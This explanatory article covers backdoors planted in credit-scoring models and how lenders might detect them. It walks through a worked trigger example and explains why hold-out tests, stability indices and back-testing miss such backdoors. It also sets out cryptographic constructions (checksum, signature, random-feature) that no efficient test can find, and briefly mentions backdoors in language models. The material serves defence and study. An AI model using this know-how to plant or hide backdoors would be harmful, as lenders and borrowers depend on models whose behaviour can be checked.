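# Backdoors in credit-scoring models from poisoned model files, and how they are detected

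## Credit-scoring models, the files they arrive in, and what a backdoor is

A credit-scoring model is a program that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default (stop repaying). Banks, card issuers and online lenders use the estimate to decide whom to lend to and on what terms. Some lenders build the model themselves, while others buy one, pay a contractor to train one, or download a pre-trained one and adapt it. A model that comes from outside may contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an application has a particular pattern of values, called the trigger. Such a model would score nearly all applicants correctly but approve (or reject) any applicant whose application contains the trigger.

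### From an application to a decision

A credit-scoring model takes one row of named fields, known as tabular data, such as age, income, requested amount and the number of missed payments on file at a credit bureau. It outputs the probability that the applicant will default within a fixed period, often a year. The lender then compares this probability with a cutoff. If the cutoff is 8%, the lender approves an applicant at 5% and rejects an applicant at 19% or sends the application to a human reviewer.

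The logistic scorecard is the oldest kind of model in use. It multiplies each field by a fixed weight, adds the results to get a total z, and converts z into a probability of default with the formula PD = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A tree ensemble uses many small decision trees instead of a weighted sum. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether income is above 30,000 or more than one payment was missed, until the applicant reaches a leaf, an end point that holds a number. Boosted ensembles, such as XGBoost and CatBoost models, add the leaf numbers to get z and apply the same formula, while a random forest averages its trees. Neural networks for tables pass the row through layers of weighted sums, and the newest come pre-trained. TabPFN, for example, was trained on synthetic tables, and its weights stay fixed afterwards. The lender gives it past loans with known outcomes along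 with the new applicant's data, and the network predicts from those examples.

The best of these models differ little in accuracy. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid (0.5 is guessing). The latest TabPFN reached 0.764, and CatBoost, the best of the tree ensembles, reached 0.750. When they cut the data to 750 records, CatBoost and plain logistic regression nearly tied, at 0.677 and 0.673. So a small lender loses little accuracy by keeping its scorecard, and Baesens and colleagues say linear models are the only approach with any claim to being an industry standard.

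Tree ensembles are still common, partly because they handle mixed numerical and categorical data, and missing values, without special treatment (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025, *CatBack*). *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) adds that finance prefers decision trees because people can interpret them, which regulators expect. That reason fits a single tree better than an ensemble of several hundred, which nobody reads in full.

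*AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that European supervisors held with 13 banks. The banks mainly used tree-based models for credit scoring, and used neural networks mainly for fraud detection, but the supervisors warn against generalising from so few banks. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, is consistent with this but covers every kind of financial AI. Gradient boosting made up 32% of all use cases, far more than any other method. Cometa's *Fintech and traditional banks supervisory perspectives* associates traditional banks with logistic scorecards, and fintech lenders with trees, ensembles and neural networks.

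### What the lender receives, and from whom

The model artifact is everything a supplier delivers as "the model". It includes the weights or trees, the preprocessing, the configuration, and the code that loads and runs them. Preprocessing turns a raw application into numbers the model can use. In the benchmark by Baesens and colleagues, it filled gaps with the median of the training data, pulled extreme values back to a limit, turned categories into numbers and rescaled the result. Most of these steps contain values computed from training data, so a person who edits them can change scores without changing the weights or trees. Configuration files can be very small. One that Prior Labs, the German company behind TabPFN, keeps on the public model hub Hugging Face is 33 bytes long and holds only the model's name. With a network like TabPFN, the batch of past loans supplied with each applicant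 also affects the prediction, although the lender usually provides that batch itself.

Tajalli and colleagues distinguish three ways to put a backdoor into a model: changing the training rows, changing the training code, or editing the finished weights. How the lender gets its model determines which of these an attacker can use.

| Route | What reaches the lender | Who could tamper | At what point |
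|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor model | A finished artifact, or only a connection to the vendor's server | The vendor's staff, or an intruder in its systems | During training or packaging; on a hosted service, at any time |
| Outsourced training | An artifact fitted to the lender's own records | The contractor, or an intruder in the contractor's systems | During training, with data, code and weights all within reach |
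| Download from a model hub | Pre-trained weights, configuration, loading code | The uploader, a thief of the uploader's account, or someone who posts an altered copy | Before the upload, or by replacing files later |
| Shared or bought data | Rows and outcomes, on which the lender trains its own model | The data supplier, or anyone able to place records in the feed | Before training |
| Periodic update | A new version of any of these | Anyone named above, or whoever controls the update channel | After the lender has tested and accepted the earlier version |

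Shared data is an easy route to overlook, because the lender's own staff train the model and may do everything correctly. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, lists credit references among the outside data feeds that could carry poisoned records into a bank's models.

How often lenders take these routes for credit scoring is not well known, and some of the evidence suggests the threat is limited. In the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the slides behind the supervisors' account, nine banks described their credit-scoring models as developed in-house and none as bought. But the banks often built these models on external risk engines, outside data or open-source libraries, and often ran them on an outside company's cloud, where the host or an intruder could in principle swap a file. Of the eight banks that answered a question about their dependence on outside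 providers, three had not assessed it. These are large banks reporting on themselves, and a small lender without a modelling team is more likely to buy a model. Across all AI uses, not just credit scoring, the UK survey found that a third of use cases came from third parties, up from 17% two years earlier. In the same survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they use, which the Bank of England attributes largely to third-party models.

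Prior Labs (2026) announced a partnership in March with Creditplus Bank, a German consumer lender, to use Prior Labs' pre-trained network, TabPFN, for predicting which private customers qualify for car loans and leases. Prior Labs offers the network through a managed online service, in a customer's private cloud, or as weights to download from Hugging Face. A lender using the online service has no weights file to inspect, while one that downloads the weights must make sure it has the right file, because copies circulate. The model card (descriptive page) for TabPFN-3 also appears under another user's Hugging Face account, though nothing suggests that anyone tampered with that copy. Prior Labs licenses its recent weights for non-commercial use, so a bank presumably gets its working version under a contract rather than as an anonymous download.

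Updates probably get less scrutiny than they should. Singh and colleagues report that none of the 13 banks lets a model keep learning on its own after deployment, which prevents the slow corruption of a live model that FINOS also describes. Every change therefore arrives as a new version, and one that differs only slightly from a trusted version may get a lighter check. Baesens and colleagues note that an outside model can change through new weights, new software or a service update, and that a lender needs a way to decide which changes need fresh validation.

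### One applicant, with and without the trigger

A hypothetical applicant is 27, earns 21,000 a year, has two missed payments on her bureau file, and asks to borrow 9,000 over 48 months to buy a car. The model's total for her is z = −1.45, which the formula converts to a 19% probability of default. The cutoff is 8%, so the lender rejects her.

Now she asks for 8,640 over 42 months and gives home repair as the purpose. A clean model might lower her estimate slightly, to 18%, but the backdoored model lowers it to 2%, and she gets the loan. The combination of amount, term and purpose is the trigger. Approval is the target outcome, the decision the attacker wants on applications carrying the trigger. This is an in-bounds trigger because each value is ordinary and only the combination is rare.

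To get from 19% to 2%, z has to fall by about 2.4. A tree ensemble could produce that drop if sixty of its several hundred trees each had a path that only this combination satisfies, ending in a leaf worth −0.04, and the sixty leaves together would give −2.4. Ordinary applicants almost never land in those leaves, so their totals stay the same. A plain scorecard adds up its fields one at a time, so three ordinary values can't have a different effect together than apart unless its builder adds a term for the combination. Anyone could see that term in the scorecard's short list of weights.

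Suppose also that the attacker altered 200 of the 100,000 rows in the training data, giving each one the trigger and the outcome "repaid". The poisoning rate, the share of training rows that the attacker has altered or added, is then 0.2%. To measure the attack success rate, a tester writes the trigger into 1,000 applications and counts how many receive the target outcome; if 970 do, the rate is 97%. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. If the backdoored model classifies 81.2% of ordinary records correctly and a model without a backdoor classifies 81.3% correctly, the backdoor has lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

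In lending, the attack success rate is meaningful only if the tester measures it on applicants whom the model rejects without the trigger. Otherwise, a model that approves 80% of applicants would have a success rate of about 80% even with no backdoor.

Tajalli and colleagues define a backdoor by two conditions. Let F be the backdoored model and T the operation that stamps the trigger onto an application x. F(T(x)) equals the target outcome for every x, and F(x) stays close to the output of a model without the backdoor for every clean x. Real attacks only approximate these conditions. Attack success rate measures how closely they meet the first, and clean accuracy the second.

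The idea in this form comes from image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who sends a neural network's design to an outside trainer and accepts the returned weights if they do well on a hold-out test, a set of ordinary records kept out of training. They also considered a user who downloads a pre-trained network and adapts it. In their best-known demonstration, a traffic-sign classifier labelled a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign, yet lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images. The techniques are now dated, but later work has kept the arrangement, including a mathematical proof set in a bank that uses an untrusted trainer. A loan application is a record rather than an image, so the trigger has to consist of field values instead of a sticker.

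### Who would gain, and which fields they control

The obvious beneficiary is the borrower. Pleiter and colleagues describe an attacker who wants a loan and manipulates the model that predicts repayment. But a single consumer loan seems a small reward for corrupting a vendor's training run. The attack seems more profitable for someone who can use the trigger many times, such as a broker who sells it to clients, or a ring that applies under many names and never intends to repay. An insider at the supplier could plant the backdoor and let others apply. An attacker could also make the trigger cause rejections, for instance to push good customers towards a rival lender, but the trigger would then have to appear in applications that other people fill in. These are all possible motives rather than known cases.

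An attacker needs access to the model file or its training data and later, perhaps months later, to the application form. Having to use the form limits which fields can serve as the trigger. An applicant can freely choose the requested amount, the term, the stated purpose and any free text, but these fields can only work as triggers if the model uses them. She also states her income and employer, though the lender may check them. She can't set her age or bureau history without using somebody else's identity. Researchers don't always observe these limits in experiments. Pleiter and colleagues chose trigger fields by their importance to the model, which is a sensible way to study vulnerability but doesn't establish whether a real applicant could fill them in as needed.

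Preprocessing further limits which triggers can work. A pipeline that caps extreme values would erase a trigger that relied on a very large amount, and one that groups amounts into broad bands would erase the difference between 8,640 and 9,000. A person may also read the application. According to the ECB, the models in its sample support human decisions, except that some banks automate small retail loans. For those loans, a low score leads to a payout without human review. Some banks also run the new model alongside their older tools for a while. A triggered applicant would then show up as a disagreement between the two, but so would many applicants whose scores differ for other reasons.

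### Fraud, adversarial examples and malware

The most familiar thing people confuse with a backdoor is a false application. If an applicant claims an income of 60,000 but earns 21,000, a model that has not been tampered with works as its makers intended, but on a wrong number. A check of her payslips would reveal the lie. The triggered application above may contain no false information. If that applicant really does want to borrow 8,640 over 42 months, a document check will find nothing wrong.

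An adversarial example is closer to a backdoor. It is an input that someone has adjusted until a model gets it wrong, although nobody tampered with the model. Gu and colleagues call such inputs "bugs in non-malicious models", whereas their own attack adds a backdoor to the model. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classifies backdoors under the training and updating of financial AI, and adversarial inputs under its deployment. An attacker using adversarial examples has to search for a weakness the model already has, whereas one using a backdoor picks the pattern in advance.

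A backdoor and an adversarial change can be hard to tell apart from a model's outputs. A change that works for many applicants could be either, since Gu and colleagues cite "universal" adversarial changes that fool a model on many different images. A borderline applicant who asks for a smaller loan and gets approved has usually found neither, because smaller loans are often safer. A strange approval is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. The behaviour is a backdoor only if somebody put it there, and the model's outputs may not reveal that.

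A model file can also carry malware, which is a different problem from a learned backdoor. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) distinguish models that someone has manipulated in training from model files that contain malicious code. Their main example of the second is pickle, a Python format for saving objects, which can run arbitrary commands when a program opens the file. An attacker might use it to steal passwords from the computer while the model goes on scoring applicants normally. A learned backdoor runs no foreign code. It consists of weights or leaf values like all the others, so a file scanner, which searches for malicious code or unsafe structures, won't detect it. The two categories overlap if an attacker hides a rule in the loading or preprocessing code that lowers the estimate whenever the trigger appears. The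 artifact then has a backdoor although its trees are clean, and reading the code could expose it.

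## Calculation: what accuracy tests can and cannot show

A lender usually checks a new scoring model on past loans whose outcomes it already knows. This catches a model that predicts badly, but a backdoored model predicts well on nearly every record. Whether the check can catch a backdoor depends on how often the trigger appears in the test data and how much a few wrong scores can change the average accuracy, both of which can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

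### How lenders validate a scoring model

The hold-out test measures clean accuracy at the lender's cutoff. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to a credit model because, if 5% of borrowers default, a model that approves everyone is right 95% of the time. Lenders therefore also report the AUC or the Gini coefficient, which is the same measure rescaled (Gini = 2 × AUC − 1, so an AUC of 0.75 is a Gini of 0.50). Both depend only on how the model ranks borrowers, whereas calibration depends on the probabilities it assigns. If a model is well calibrated, about 5% of the borrowers to whom it gives a 5% probability of default will default.

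Other checks continue once the model is in use. The population stability index compares the spread of scores today with the spread at development. It is the sum of (a − e) × ln(a/e) over all score bands, where a is the share of applicants in a band today and e is the share at development. The lender may also run a challenger, a second model built independently, on the same applications. A year or more later, it can back-test the model by comparing predicted defaults with actual defaults.

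The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, lists testing on records and periods outside the training data, back-testing, outlier analysis and benchmarking against other models. The guidance isn't binding and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so a small lender that buys its model largely falls outside it. It acknowledges that a vendor may withhold code and data, but it deals with error and misuse and doesn't discuss deliberate tampering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, withdrew the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models and announced a coming request for information on banks' use of AI. The ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) give exact formulas, but only for the models that banks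 use to calculate their required capital.

### The hold-out test

The trigger from the earlier example (8,640 over 42 months for home repair) would appear by chance in 1 ordinary application in 100,000 if 1 applicant in 500 asked for that amount, 1 in 20 chose that term and 1 in 10 gave that purpose, and the three were independent. The chance that a hold-out test of 10,000 records contains no triggered record would then be (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 90%.

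If a record containing the trigger does appear in a test of 10,000 records, it changes accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. A measured accuracy of 81.3% has a standard error of about 0.39 points from random sampling, roughly forty times that effect. The lender knows outcomes only for loans it made, and most of those borrowers repaid, so the backdoored model's approval will usually match the recorded outcome and not count as an error. AUC is a little more sensitive. With 500 defaulters in the test, misranking one can lower AUC by up to 0.002, but an AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.013 in a test of that size.

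These figures assume that planting the backdoor doesn't reduce the model's accuracy on other applicants. It often does, slightly. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) planted backdoors in simple image classifiers and lost at most 3.3 points of accuracy on clean inputs, usually less than one. A lender could detect a three-point loss on 10,000 records if it knew how accurate a clean version of the model would be, but it rarely knows this. Even with that baseline, it would need about 600,000 records for a loss of 0.1 points to equal two standard errors.

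If a tester examines n randomly drawn applications and finds no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is because the probability of n good results in a row is (1 − p)^n when the failure rate is p, and this falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Every credit model makes many wrong predictions, so "failure" has to mean something rarer, which could be an approval for which a reviewer can find no grounds. After 10,000 applications without such a failure, the tester can put the rate below about 3 in 10,000, with the same confidence. To have a 95% chance of encountering the 1-in-100,000 trigger at least once, the tester needs about 300,000 applications.

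The bound holds only for applications drawn from the same population as the test records, and triggered applications are not, because an attacker adds the trigger deliberately. The same model can fail on 1 in 100,000 ordinary applications and on 97% of triggered ones. In the earlier notation, the bound limits how often F is wrong on a random x, but not how often it is wrong on T(x). Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, where a bank that outsources its loan classifier cannot rely on random spot-checks to show how the classifier behaves on inputs that are rare in the bank's data.

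### Searching for the trigger

A tester could instead make up applications and look for a combination of values that sharply lowers the estimated risk. With 60 columns, there are 34,220 ways to choose three. If each column has 50 possible values, each choice allows 125,000 combinations, for a total of about 4.3 billion. A computer that scores 10,000 applications a second could try them all on a single applicant in five days. However, the tester doesn't know that the trigger uses three columns. With four, there are more than 3 trillion combinations, and the search takes nearly ten years.

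In another way the count overstates the work, because each made-up application tests many combinations at once. If the tester fills all 60 columns at random, a given three-value trigger appears in one application out of 125,000 on average, and a batch of 375,000 has a 95% chance of including it. Scoring that batch takes under a minute. Recognising the trigger's effect is harder, because random applications describe impossible people with no known outcomes, and a clean model gives some of them strange scores too. About three unexpectedly low estimates among 375,000 won't stand out unless the tester has something to compare them with. Purpose-built backdoor detectors are designed to search more cleverly.

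### Monitoring and back-testing

Suppose the lender makes 50,000 loans in a year and 20 of the borrowers used the trigger. If each of ten score bands held 10% of applicants when the model was developed, and the 20 move from a risky band to the safest, the stability index rises from zero to about 0.000003. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as stable.

Back-testing is slightly better at detecting the backdoor. At a 5% default rate, the lender expects 2,500 defaults among 50,000 loans, with a standard deviation of √(50,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 49. If all 20 triggered loans default as well, they raise the total by 0.4 standard deviations.

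The ECB has banks run a Jeffreys test, which uses the number of loans and defaults to calculate the probability that the true default rate is below the model's estimate. A very small probability means that the model probably underestimates risk. With 2,500 defaults the probability is about 0.50, and with 2,520 it is about 0.34, which is too large to prompt action. The test also assumes that loans default independently, which they don't in practice. A weak economy that pushed the default rate from 5.0% to 5.3% would add 150 defaults.

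The test is more likely to detect the fraud when the lender runs it on each rating grade separately, as the ECB's instructions also require. A triggered applicant with a 2% estimate is placed among the safest borrowers, where defaults are few. In a grade of 5,000 loans, the lender expects 100 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 10, so 20 extra defaults add two standard deviations and lower the p-value to about 0.02. In a grade of 1,000 loans, the same 20 would add four and a half standard deviations. The test could therefore detect a fraud ring that used one trigger heavily, but only after the lender had lost the money.

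A p-value below 0.05 in one grade would be ambiguous, because a lender with ten perfectly calibrated grades should still expect at least one about 40% of the time. The Federal Reserve lists adjustment, recalibration and redevelopment as possible responses when outcomes persistently differ from a model's estimates. Recalibration would raise the grade's estimated default rate from 2% to 2.4% and leave the backdoor in place. Redevelopment on clean data would remove the backdoor, though only incidentally.

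Back-testing also covers only loans the lender made. If the backdoor's target outcome is rejection, the lender makes no loan and has no default to count.

### Comparison with a challenger model

An independent challenger model gives the lender a second estimate for every applicant, which an average across applicants cannot provide. The backdoored model puts the applicant from the earlier example at 2%, while the challenger would put her at about 18%.

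Models that have not been tampered with also disagree. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that many models can reach similar overall accuracy while making errors on different people. They treat this as a normal result of training, not a fault of the supplier, so disagreement alone is not a sign of tampering.

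*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) compares neural networks trained on a full dataset with earlier networks trained on part of it. On a credit dataset, the decision changed for 5.0% of test cases when the earlier network was trained on half the data, and for 2.9% when it was trained on 95%. On US mortgage data, the figures were 4.2% and 0.7%. Networks built to account for uncertainty in their predictions changed more decisions after the larger update. At 2.9%, the hypothetical lender's 50,000 cases would produce 1,450 disagreements, and the 20 triggered ones would not stand out among them.

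The size of the gap is probably more useful than the number of disagreements. Most ordinary reversals presumably happen near the cutoff, where a shift from 7.5% to 8.5% is enough. A gap of 16 percentage points should be less common, so the lender can review the applicants with the largest gaps first. In principle, this could expose any kind of trigger, including one that causes rejections, if the comparison includes triggered applications and the challenger is trained on rows the attacker didn't touch. To meet the first condition, the lender has to run the challenger on live applications, not only when accepting the model. If the lender trains both models on the same bought data, both may learn the backdoor and give triggered applications similar scores.

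*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) tests a closely related method on image classifiers. A consumer authority orders a model from a training service, supplying the data and knowing the training recipe. The authority also trains 14 clean and 14 backdoored models itself. It measures how far the delivered model's raw outputs are from those of the clean models, and uses the models it trained to set the distance above which it treats a model as backdoored. On normally trained networks, using only ordinary test images, the method classified about 26 of 28 models correctly on each of the two main datasets. The clean and backdoored models were equally accurate on those images, so the raw outputs contained evidence of backdoors that the accuracy scores did not.

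That is encouraging for lenders, but it may not carry over well to credit models. Berta and colleagues planted backdoors by teaching the network a whole category of foreign images, which seems a much larger change than teaching it one rare combination of loan terms. The method also requires the clean training data, which a lender has when it outsources training on its own records but not when it buys a finished model. A lender that has the data may already retrain models as part of validation. In its summary of the ECB's guide to internal models, the consultancy Management Solutions lists the randomness of training among the things that validators of machine-learning models must challenge.

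### Monotonicity, rounding and review of approvals

Lenders also have checks on how a score responds to changes, and on individual approvals. The case below for using them against backdoors is based on reasoning, not experimental evidence.

A monotonicity check involves raising one field, holding the rest fixed and looking for scores that move the wrong way. A higher income shouldn't raise the estimated risk, for example. A check on income won't find a trigger made of amount, term and purpose, because a higher income can lower the estimate whether or not the trigger is present. A check on the amount can find it, because raising the request from 8,630 to 8,640 would cut the estimate from 18% to 2%, and a larger loan shouldn't be safer. The check supplies the trigger amount, so it only needs ordinary applications that already have the trigger's term and purpose. At the rates assumed above,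 50 out of 10,000 applications do, but the steps must be fine enough to land on 8,640. An unconstrained tree ensemble may break monotonicity in many small ways without tampering, so it is the size of the drop that suggests a backdoor.

The lender can also require a monotonic model, in which the estimated risk never falls as the loan amount rises. XGBoost and similar tools offer this option. An estimate of 2% at 8,640 then forces an estimate of 2% or less at every smaller amount for the same applicant, term and purpose. If half of all applicants ask for 8,640 or less, the trigger would cover 1 ordinary application in 400 instead of 1 in 100,000, and a hold-out test of 10,000 applications would contain about 25 such applications. The lender would have to confirm the constraint in the delivered trees, since a dishonest supplier could falsely claim it. This method doesn't work on a trigger made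 only of categories with no natural order, such as loan purpose.

Rounding works against triggers that rely on exact numbers. In the bank example from Goldwasser and colleagues, the trigger sits in the last digits of the requested amount. If the lender rounds amounts to the nearest 100 before the model receives them, 8,640 becomes 8,600 and the trigger in the running example fails. The lender can also use rounding as a test, by scoring each application both as received and rounded. A jump from 2% to 18% when the amount changes by only 40 would be hard to explain without tampering. The rounding has to happen outside the delivered artifact, because otherwise the supplier controls it.

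Triggers made of categories or wide ranges survive rounding. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some backdoors escape every efficient test. They also analyse a defence related to rounding, which adds random noise to the inputs. This defence requires the user to know roughly how large a change the trigger makes, and an attacker who knows the noise in advance can prepare for it.

Reviewers can also read the approved applications. If they check a random 1% of approved loans, they have about an 18% chance of finding at least one of the 20 triggered ones. They would do better to select files that show both a very low estimated default risk and recent missed payments. That could expose a trigger that gets clearly weak applicants approved, but probably not one that moves borderline applicants just past the approval cutoff.

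A single triggered file may look like an oddity of the model. The ECB has banks report how often staff override the model's rating, but a count wouldn't reveal that twenty overrides had the same cause. A stronger sign of a backdoor is the same combination of amount, term and purpose in many files. If that combination occurs in 1 in 100,000 loans, it has about a 39% chance of appearing at all in a book of 50,000, and it would hardly ever appear more than two or three times, so twenty is far too many to be chance. A lender that tabulated the defaults in its safest grade by amount, term and purpose could notice this without knowing the trigger, as long as the borrowers had all used the same values. It would still have to rule out innocent repeats, since a popular loan offer or a broker's standard quote also gives many applicants identical terms.

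## Proof: backdoors that no efficient test can find

A lender's ordinary checks catch some triggers and miss others. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can find certain backdoors, provided that some well-studied problems in cryptography are as hard as they appear to be. Whether the proofs apply to a credit-scoring model depends on its type, its number of inputs and how much of it the lender can see.

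### The outsourced loan classifier

In the paper's example, a bank outsources its loan classifier to a company called Snoogle, which also sells a "profile-cleaning" service. Snoogle tells each paying customer which small details to change so that the bank's model approves the loan.

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The first, Backdoor, replaces honest training. It uses the same data and returns a classifier F and a secret backdoor key. The second, Activate, takes an application x and the key, and returns an altered application x′. The altered application must lie within a small fixed distance of the original, and F(x′) must equal −F(x), where +1 means approval and −1 means rejection. Snoogle's customers pay to have Activate run on their applications. Unlike a fixed trigger, Activate can change each application differently.

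The definition of undetectability uses a third algorithm, Train, which is the honest training that Snoogle claims to have done. A tester receives a model that came from either Train or Backdoor and has to guess which. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time tester does noticeably better than chance. A polynomial-time tester's work grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the security parameter, which sets the length of the key. An advantage over guessing is too small to be noticeable if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other fixed power of 1/n as n grows.

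Whether a tester can find a backdoor depends largely on what she can examine. Statistic access gives her only averages such as accuracy, which is all a hold-out test provides. Black-box access lets her submit any application and see the decision. White-box access gives her the complete model, including every weight.

None of these testers has an application that Activate has altered, so the proofs cover a bank that examines a model before using it. Once customers use the backdoor, the bank's records contain altered applications, and comparing the model with an independent challenger model could still expose them.

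Goldwasser and colleagues also define a backdoor as non-replicable if a person who sees many altered applications, even ones she chose herself, gains no ability to produce a new one. This property protects Snoogle's income, because a customer who has bought one cleaned profile can't work out how to clean a friend's.

### A secret checksum

The simplest construction adds a hidden check to an existing neural network. The attacker divides the network's inputs into n groups and picks a secret bit, 0 or 1, for each group. The check counts the non-negative inputs in each group and compares the count's parity (odd or even) with the group's secret bit. If all n groups match, then instead of its normal result the model outputs the sign of one particular input, which the attacker has set to produce the decision he wants. Otherwise, the model behaves as before.

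The chance that a randomly chosen secret matches any given application by accident is 2^(−n). With 20 groups that is about one in a million, and Goldwasser and colleagues consider values of n such as 2,048. An attacker who knows the secret can make any application pass by flipping the sign of one input in each group that doesn't match, which takes at most n changes, plus one more to set the decision. If preprocessing has rescaled the inputs around zero, a value just below average needs only a small increase to change sign.

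This version has two weaknesses. First, anyone who reads the network's structure can find the check. Second, that reader, or anyone who collects enough altered applications, can work out how to pass the check and use the backdoor without paying.

### A digital signature in place of the checksum

A digital signature removes the second weakness. The signer uses a private signing key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone can check the signature with a public verification key. Nobody without the signing key can produce a valid signature in a feasible time, even after seeing valid signatures on many other messages. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography already assumes that they do.

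The attacker treats an application as three parts, x = (w, y, σ). Most of the application is w, a single bit y states the wanted decision, and σ is a block of n bits with room for a signature. If h is the honest model, the backdoored model is:

F(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The backdoor key is the signing key. To get a customer approved, Snoogle keeps w unchanged, sets y to 0, computes the signature of (w, y) and writes it into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits of the application. In the bank example these bits are the last digits of the loan amount, but the proof requires only that the attacker can fill in some block of input bits.

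F and h give the same output on every application except those that contain a valid signature. Suppose an efficient tester without the signing key could find an application on which they differ. That application would contain a valid signature, so she would have forged one, which the assumption rules out. Both models therefore give the same output on every application she can construct, and she can't determine from the outputs which model she has.

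The argument holds even if the tester has the honest model for comparison. It also holds if she has read F and found the verification key, because that key is public by design. She would then know that the model has a backdoor, but still couldn't find an application that triggers it.

Each signature also belongs to one particular w, so a customer's cleaned profile is useless to anyone with different details. A lender can expose a fixed trigger that many borrowers share by tabulating defaults by amount, term and purpose, but this method may miss a signature-based backdoor because applications with different signatures need not share any values.

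### Networks whose weights the lender can inspect

Goldwasser and colleagues make no attempt to hide the signature check from someone who reads the model. For their white-box results they turn to simpler networks in which random numbers make up the whole first layer. The main example, known as random Fourier features, decides by the sign of a weighted sum of cosines:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

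The honest algorithm draws the numbers in each gᵢ from a normal distribution, draws each bᵢ at random between 0 and 1, and then fits only the outer weights wᵢ to the data. The attacker follows the same procedure on the same data but draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, in which the product of gᵢ and the backdoor key is always very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding the key to an application then shifts every cosine by an odd number of half turns, which changes the sign of every term in the sum and turns a rejection into an approval.

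To detect this backdoor, a tester would have to tell the attacker's random numbers from ordinary ones. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a tester who could do this could also solve lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid. Cryptographers believe these problems are too hard even for quantum computers and have based new encryption methods on that belief.

The attacker tampers only with the random numbers. Even if a bank supplied the training data, prescribed the algorithm and checked that Snoogle carried out every step, the backdoor would still be there. The result also holds for any method of fitting the outer weights, including those meant to make a model robust against small changes in its inputs.

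The second white-box example is a network of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. The model approves an application if the average output of these units exceeds a threshold. The attacker's random weights vary slightly more than they should along a secret direction involving only a few inputs. Moving an application in that direction spreads the units' values more widely. Since only negative values become zero, the wider spread raises the average output above the threshold. The backdoor can therefore change a rejection to an approval but not the reverse. Its secrecy depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting such a direction in random data. Researchers connect that difficulty to the planted clique problem, that of detecting whether someone has hidden a group of mutually connected points in a large random network.

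Both white-box backdoors are easy to copy. Activate adds the same key, or a fixed multiple of it, to every application, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can find what was added by subtracting. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. The networks they use also differ from those in common use, where training adjusts every layer.

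### Pre-trained and obfuscated networks

A white-box proof needs a description of weights that contain no backdoor. For a random layer, that description is a known distribution, but nobody has one for a network after long training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem for pre-trained image classifiers by adding random noise to some weights in the final layers of a clean network. If the noise is small compared with the gap between the network's top two scores, the noisy network gives the same answers as the original, so a fair detector has to classify it as clean.

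The backdoored network contains the same kind of noise as the clean network, plus a small component along secret directions that each involve few inputs. This component carries the trigger's signal from layer to layer. Telling the two networks apart is then at least as hard as sparse PCA.

Choudhary and colleagues also built the attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, its success rate was between 93.5% and 99.6% for three network designs. Across nine combinations of design and dataset, three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

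The backdoored networks lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of clean accuracy. That is hard to reconcile with the theorem, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test. If the noisy clean network gives the same answers as the original, and no efficient test can distinguish it from the backdoored one, all three networks should be about equally accurate. The theorem's guarantee is for layers that grow ever wider, and it may hold only loosely at the sizes used in the experiments. A lender that had the original file could compare it with the backdoored one.

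The method works on networks that end in ordinary fully connected layers, which could include networks for tabular data. But the trigger is a faint change spread over an image, and an applicant cannot make that kind of change on a loan form.

Another line of work uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that two with the same behaviour become impossible to tell apart. Choudhary and colleagues report that Kalavasis and co-authors used it to plant undetectable backdoors in arbitrary neural networks and in language models, but that the technique remains impractical. A lender could also ask why a supplier had scrambled a scoring model, although the supplier might answer that it was protecting trade secrets.

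### How far the theorems reach into credit scoring

The signature construction needs an input longer than the signature, and loan applications are short. Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, produces 512-bit signatures. A hypothetical application with 60 columns and 50 possible values in each carries about 339 bits, and the applicant controls only a few of those columns. If she can choose any whole-number amount from 1,000 to 50,000, any term from 6 to 84 months and one of ten purposes, she has about 39 million possible combinations, or 25 bits.

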